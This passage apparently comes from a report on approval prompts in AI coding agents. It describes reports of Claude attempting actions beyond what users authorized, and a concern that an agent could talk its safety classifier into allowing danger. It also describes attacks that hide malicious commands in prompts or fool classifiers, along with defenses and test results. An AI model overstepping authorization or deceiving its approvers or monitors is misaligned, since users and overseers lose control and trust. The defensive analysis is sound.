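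In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The last display stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, while people reading the log had to work that out themselves. It isn't clear that this improved decisions. Each group had only 20 people, and the adjusted difference from the log ranged from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The overall trend still suggests that the display matters.

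Better decisions took more time. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts would take a developer about 55 minutes, and reviewers in the study still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions.

Shorter prompts are not necessarily clearer, either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found uninformative approval prompts in 31 of them. Approving a routine-looking command such as `python3 setup.py` permits whatever the script contains. Displaying the missing information near the prompt may not be enough. In the browser game, players approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, even though a log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server.

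### Checkmarx's proposed defenses

Checkmarx recommended several changes to approval prompts in December 2025, and was candid about the weaknesses of most of them.

Checkmarx wanted agents to make the prompt stand out from the surrounding text, and suggested that users choose agents with richer interfaces than a terminal. A stronger boundary would have made it harder to mistake the planted security report for an offer from Claude. But richer interfaces also give attackers more formatting to exploit, as Checkmarx's work on Copilot Chat showed, so the agent has to neutralize formatting in outside text before displaying it.

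A limit on length would have kept the calculator command from disappearing above the edge of the window. Checkmarx didn't consider this a substantial defense on its own. Long commands are sometimes necessary, and splitting them into several smaller prompts would interrupt users more often when they already approve almost everything.

Checkmarx also recommended the usual fix for command injection, which is to pass a command's arguments, such as file names, to the operating system separately. This would have stopped the file-name attack and would make hostile commands easier to spot in other cases. It would be hard to apply everywhere because developers use the shell partly to combine commands.

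The tampered one-line description needs a different remedy. Checkmarx suggested generating the description only after the rest of the prompt is complete, so it reflects the actual command. This is sensible, but if a language model writes the description, reassuring text inside the command could mislead that model too.

Another proposal was to check each prompt before showing it, by comparing commands with an approved list, looking for suspicious patterns and testing whether the description matches the action. Checkmarx acknowledged that these checks would block some legitimate work and that attackers would adapt. A language model doing the checking would also be open to prompt injection.

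Checkmarx thought sandboxing could be the best solution but doubted that a coding agent could remain useful inside one. Unlike the other proposals, a sandbox can limit the damage after a user approves something harmful, including a malicious package. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that sandboxes were safe but took a lot of maintenance, because users had to configure each new capability.

Claude Code has since made this easier. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands have no network access by default, and in auto mode Claude lists the addresses a command needs. The classifier reviews the list along with the command, and approval gives only that command access to those addresses. Checkmarx's doubt therefore looks less persuasive than it did in 2025, though the protection still depends on the classifier recognizing a bad address.

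### A trusted program that describes the action

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes that a separate program, rather than the agent, write the approval prompt. This program would intercept each action, determine what it does and describe it to the user. Weng calls the goal consent integrity. The idea comes from digital signatures and hardware wallets, which show a transaction on a trusted screen because malicious software may control the computer's display.

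Consent integrity has four conditions:

- The description comes from the action itself and ignores the agent's account of it.
- It includes every fact that matters for security, such as network connections, access to passwords and permanent deletion.
- The agent cannot draw over the prompt or answer it.
- Only the action the user approved can run.

The program meets the last condition by computing a fingerprint of the approved action and blocking any action whose fingerprint differs. It meets the first two by stripping out padding, decoding disguised text and reading any script that the command would start. In Weng's example, the agent's description is "Apply the recommended editor settings," while the trusted program warns that the command would run code from the internet. No program can work out the effects of every command, so Weng's design labels those it can't work out "uninspectable"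 and sends them to the user.

Claude Code displays the command as well as a summary, so Weng's description of current agents as asking users to approve a summary is too strong for it. In Checkmarx's demonstrations, the improvement would be a brief description of what the command does, without the text that buried the command.

Weng built a prototype of the analysis and tested it on two public collections. The prototype gave no warning for 10.0% of the 1,330 known abuses from GTFOBins, a catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. It marked 87.0% of the 28,798 commands in tldr-pages, a collection of everyday usage examples, as uninspectable.

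Both results depend on the prototype's list of trusted programs. Every silent pass involved a program on the list, and most of the uninspectable commands involved programs missing from it. A longer list means fewer interruptions but more silent passes. The 87% figure may overstate interruptions in daily work, because tldr-pages covers thousands of tools and most developers use only a few of them regularly.

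The warning is also less useful than the 90% detection rate suggests. The prototype identified a specific danger in 405 of the 1,330 abuses, or about 30%. It marked another 792, or 60%, only as uninspectable, and it applied that label even more often to ordinary commands. A user who saw the label would have little reason to suspect an attack and would probably get used to approving commands marked that way.

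Weng also tested 22 simulated Lies-in-the-Loop cases and related disguises. The prototype explained or flagged all of them, but Weng wrote both the cases and the analyzer. The prototype had no protected display and did not intercept actions from a real agent, so those parts of the design remain untested. It is also unknown whether people would understand the descriptions.

One part of the design already works in a released product. *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) tested a version of the agent OpenClaw that showed the user a fragment of a command and then ran the whole command. The next version compared the displayed text with the full command and rejected the mismatch in all three trials. That comparison would not have stopped Checkmarx's calculator demonstrations, because Claude Code ran exactly the command it had displayed.

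### Replacing the user with a classifier

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, removes most approval prompts. Claude Code can read files and edit them inside the project without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which is a language model. A fast first stage errs toward blocking, and anything it flags gets a slower review with written reasoning. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue.

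The classifier reads the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations, the descriptions attached to commands and the output of tools. If the classifier read the explanations, Claude could persuade it to allow something dangerous, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. An attacker's text usually enters the session through tool output. A separate check scans that output and warns Claude about suspicious instructions.

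This design would keep the planted GitHub issue and the tampered description away from the classifier. But in Checkmarx's demonstrations, much of the misleading text was inside the command, which the classifier has to read. The classifier would probably do better than a hurried developer, because it receives the whole command, including the beginning that can scroll off a developer's screen, and Anthropic instructs it to judge a chain of commands as one action. The invented security report could still influence it. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of Lies-in-the-Loop against auto mode.

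### How well auto mode works

In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what the user had authorized. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorize Claude to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure." The August experiment doesn't contradict that advice, since it measured typical reviewers, few of whom were careful.

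In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave auto mode a harder test in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using requests that left it unclear which files, jobs or services the agent could change. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions. Many of those it missed were file edits that the classifier never reviewed, but the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did review. Ji and colleagues caution that these rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. They did not test prompt injection.

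In July, Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test auto mode. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without permission checks, so the test could show little about what auto mode added. Willison asked for more independent confirmation and doubted that auto mode could stop a malicious package whose installation looked like a normal part of the job. On August 27, Willison (2026) reported that another researcher had successfully attacked auto mode, and agreed with him that agents exposed to attackers need a sandbox.

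Anthropic has also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is useful because the actions were real, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

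### The move to auto mode by default

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default could keep it. By November 12, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions including a special configuration for health data.

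Users in auto mode may see few approval prompts, but some remain. Users can require them for particular commands, and Claude Code starts asking again after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Prompts that appear just after these repeated blocks deserve more attention than a routine request to run a test.

### Running a command before approving it

Neither a user nor auto mode's classifier can judge a command reliably if its harmful part is in code they haven't seen. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. The same command can delete the source code if the project's build file contains instructions to do so.

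The Caper system first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It records which files the command changes and whether the command tries to read passwords or connect to other computers. A language model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state.

On tasks with harmful code hidden inside a tool, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper cut harmful outcomes from 62.7% to 6.9%. Caper blocked 2.0% of matching tasks with harmless tools. Both systems used an OpenAI model to make decisions, so 62.7% is not the failure rate of auto mode as Anthropic ships it.

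A trial run could have helped with Checkmarx's malicious npm package, because the reverse shell would have had to attempt a connection. A trial run would be less reliable against a program that detects the sandbox or waits to do harm. Caper's researchers did not test attackers who adapted in these ways.
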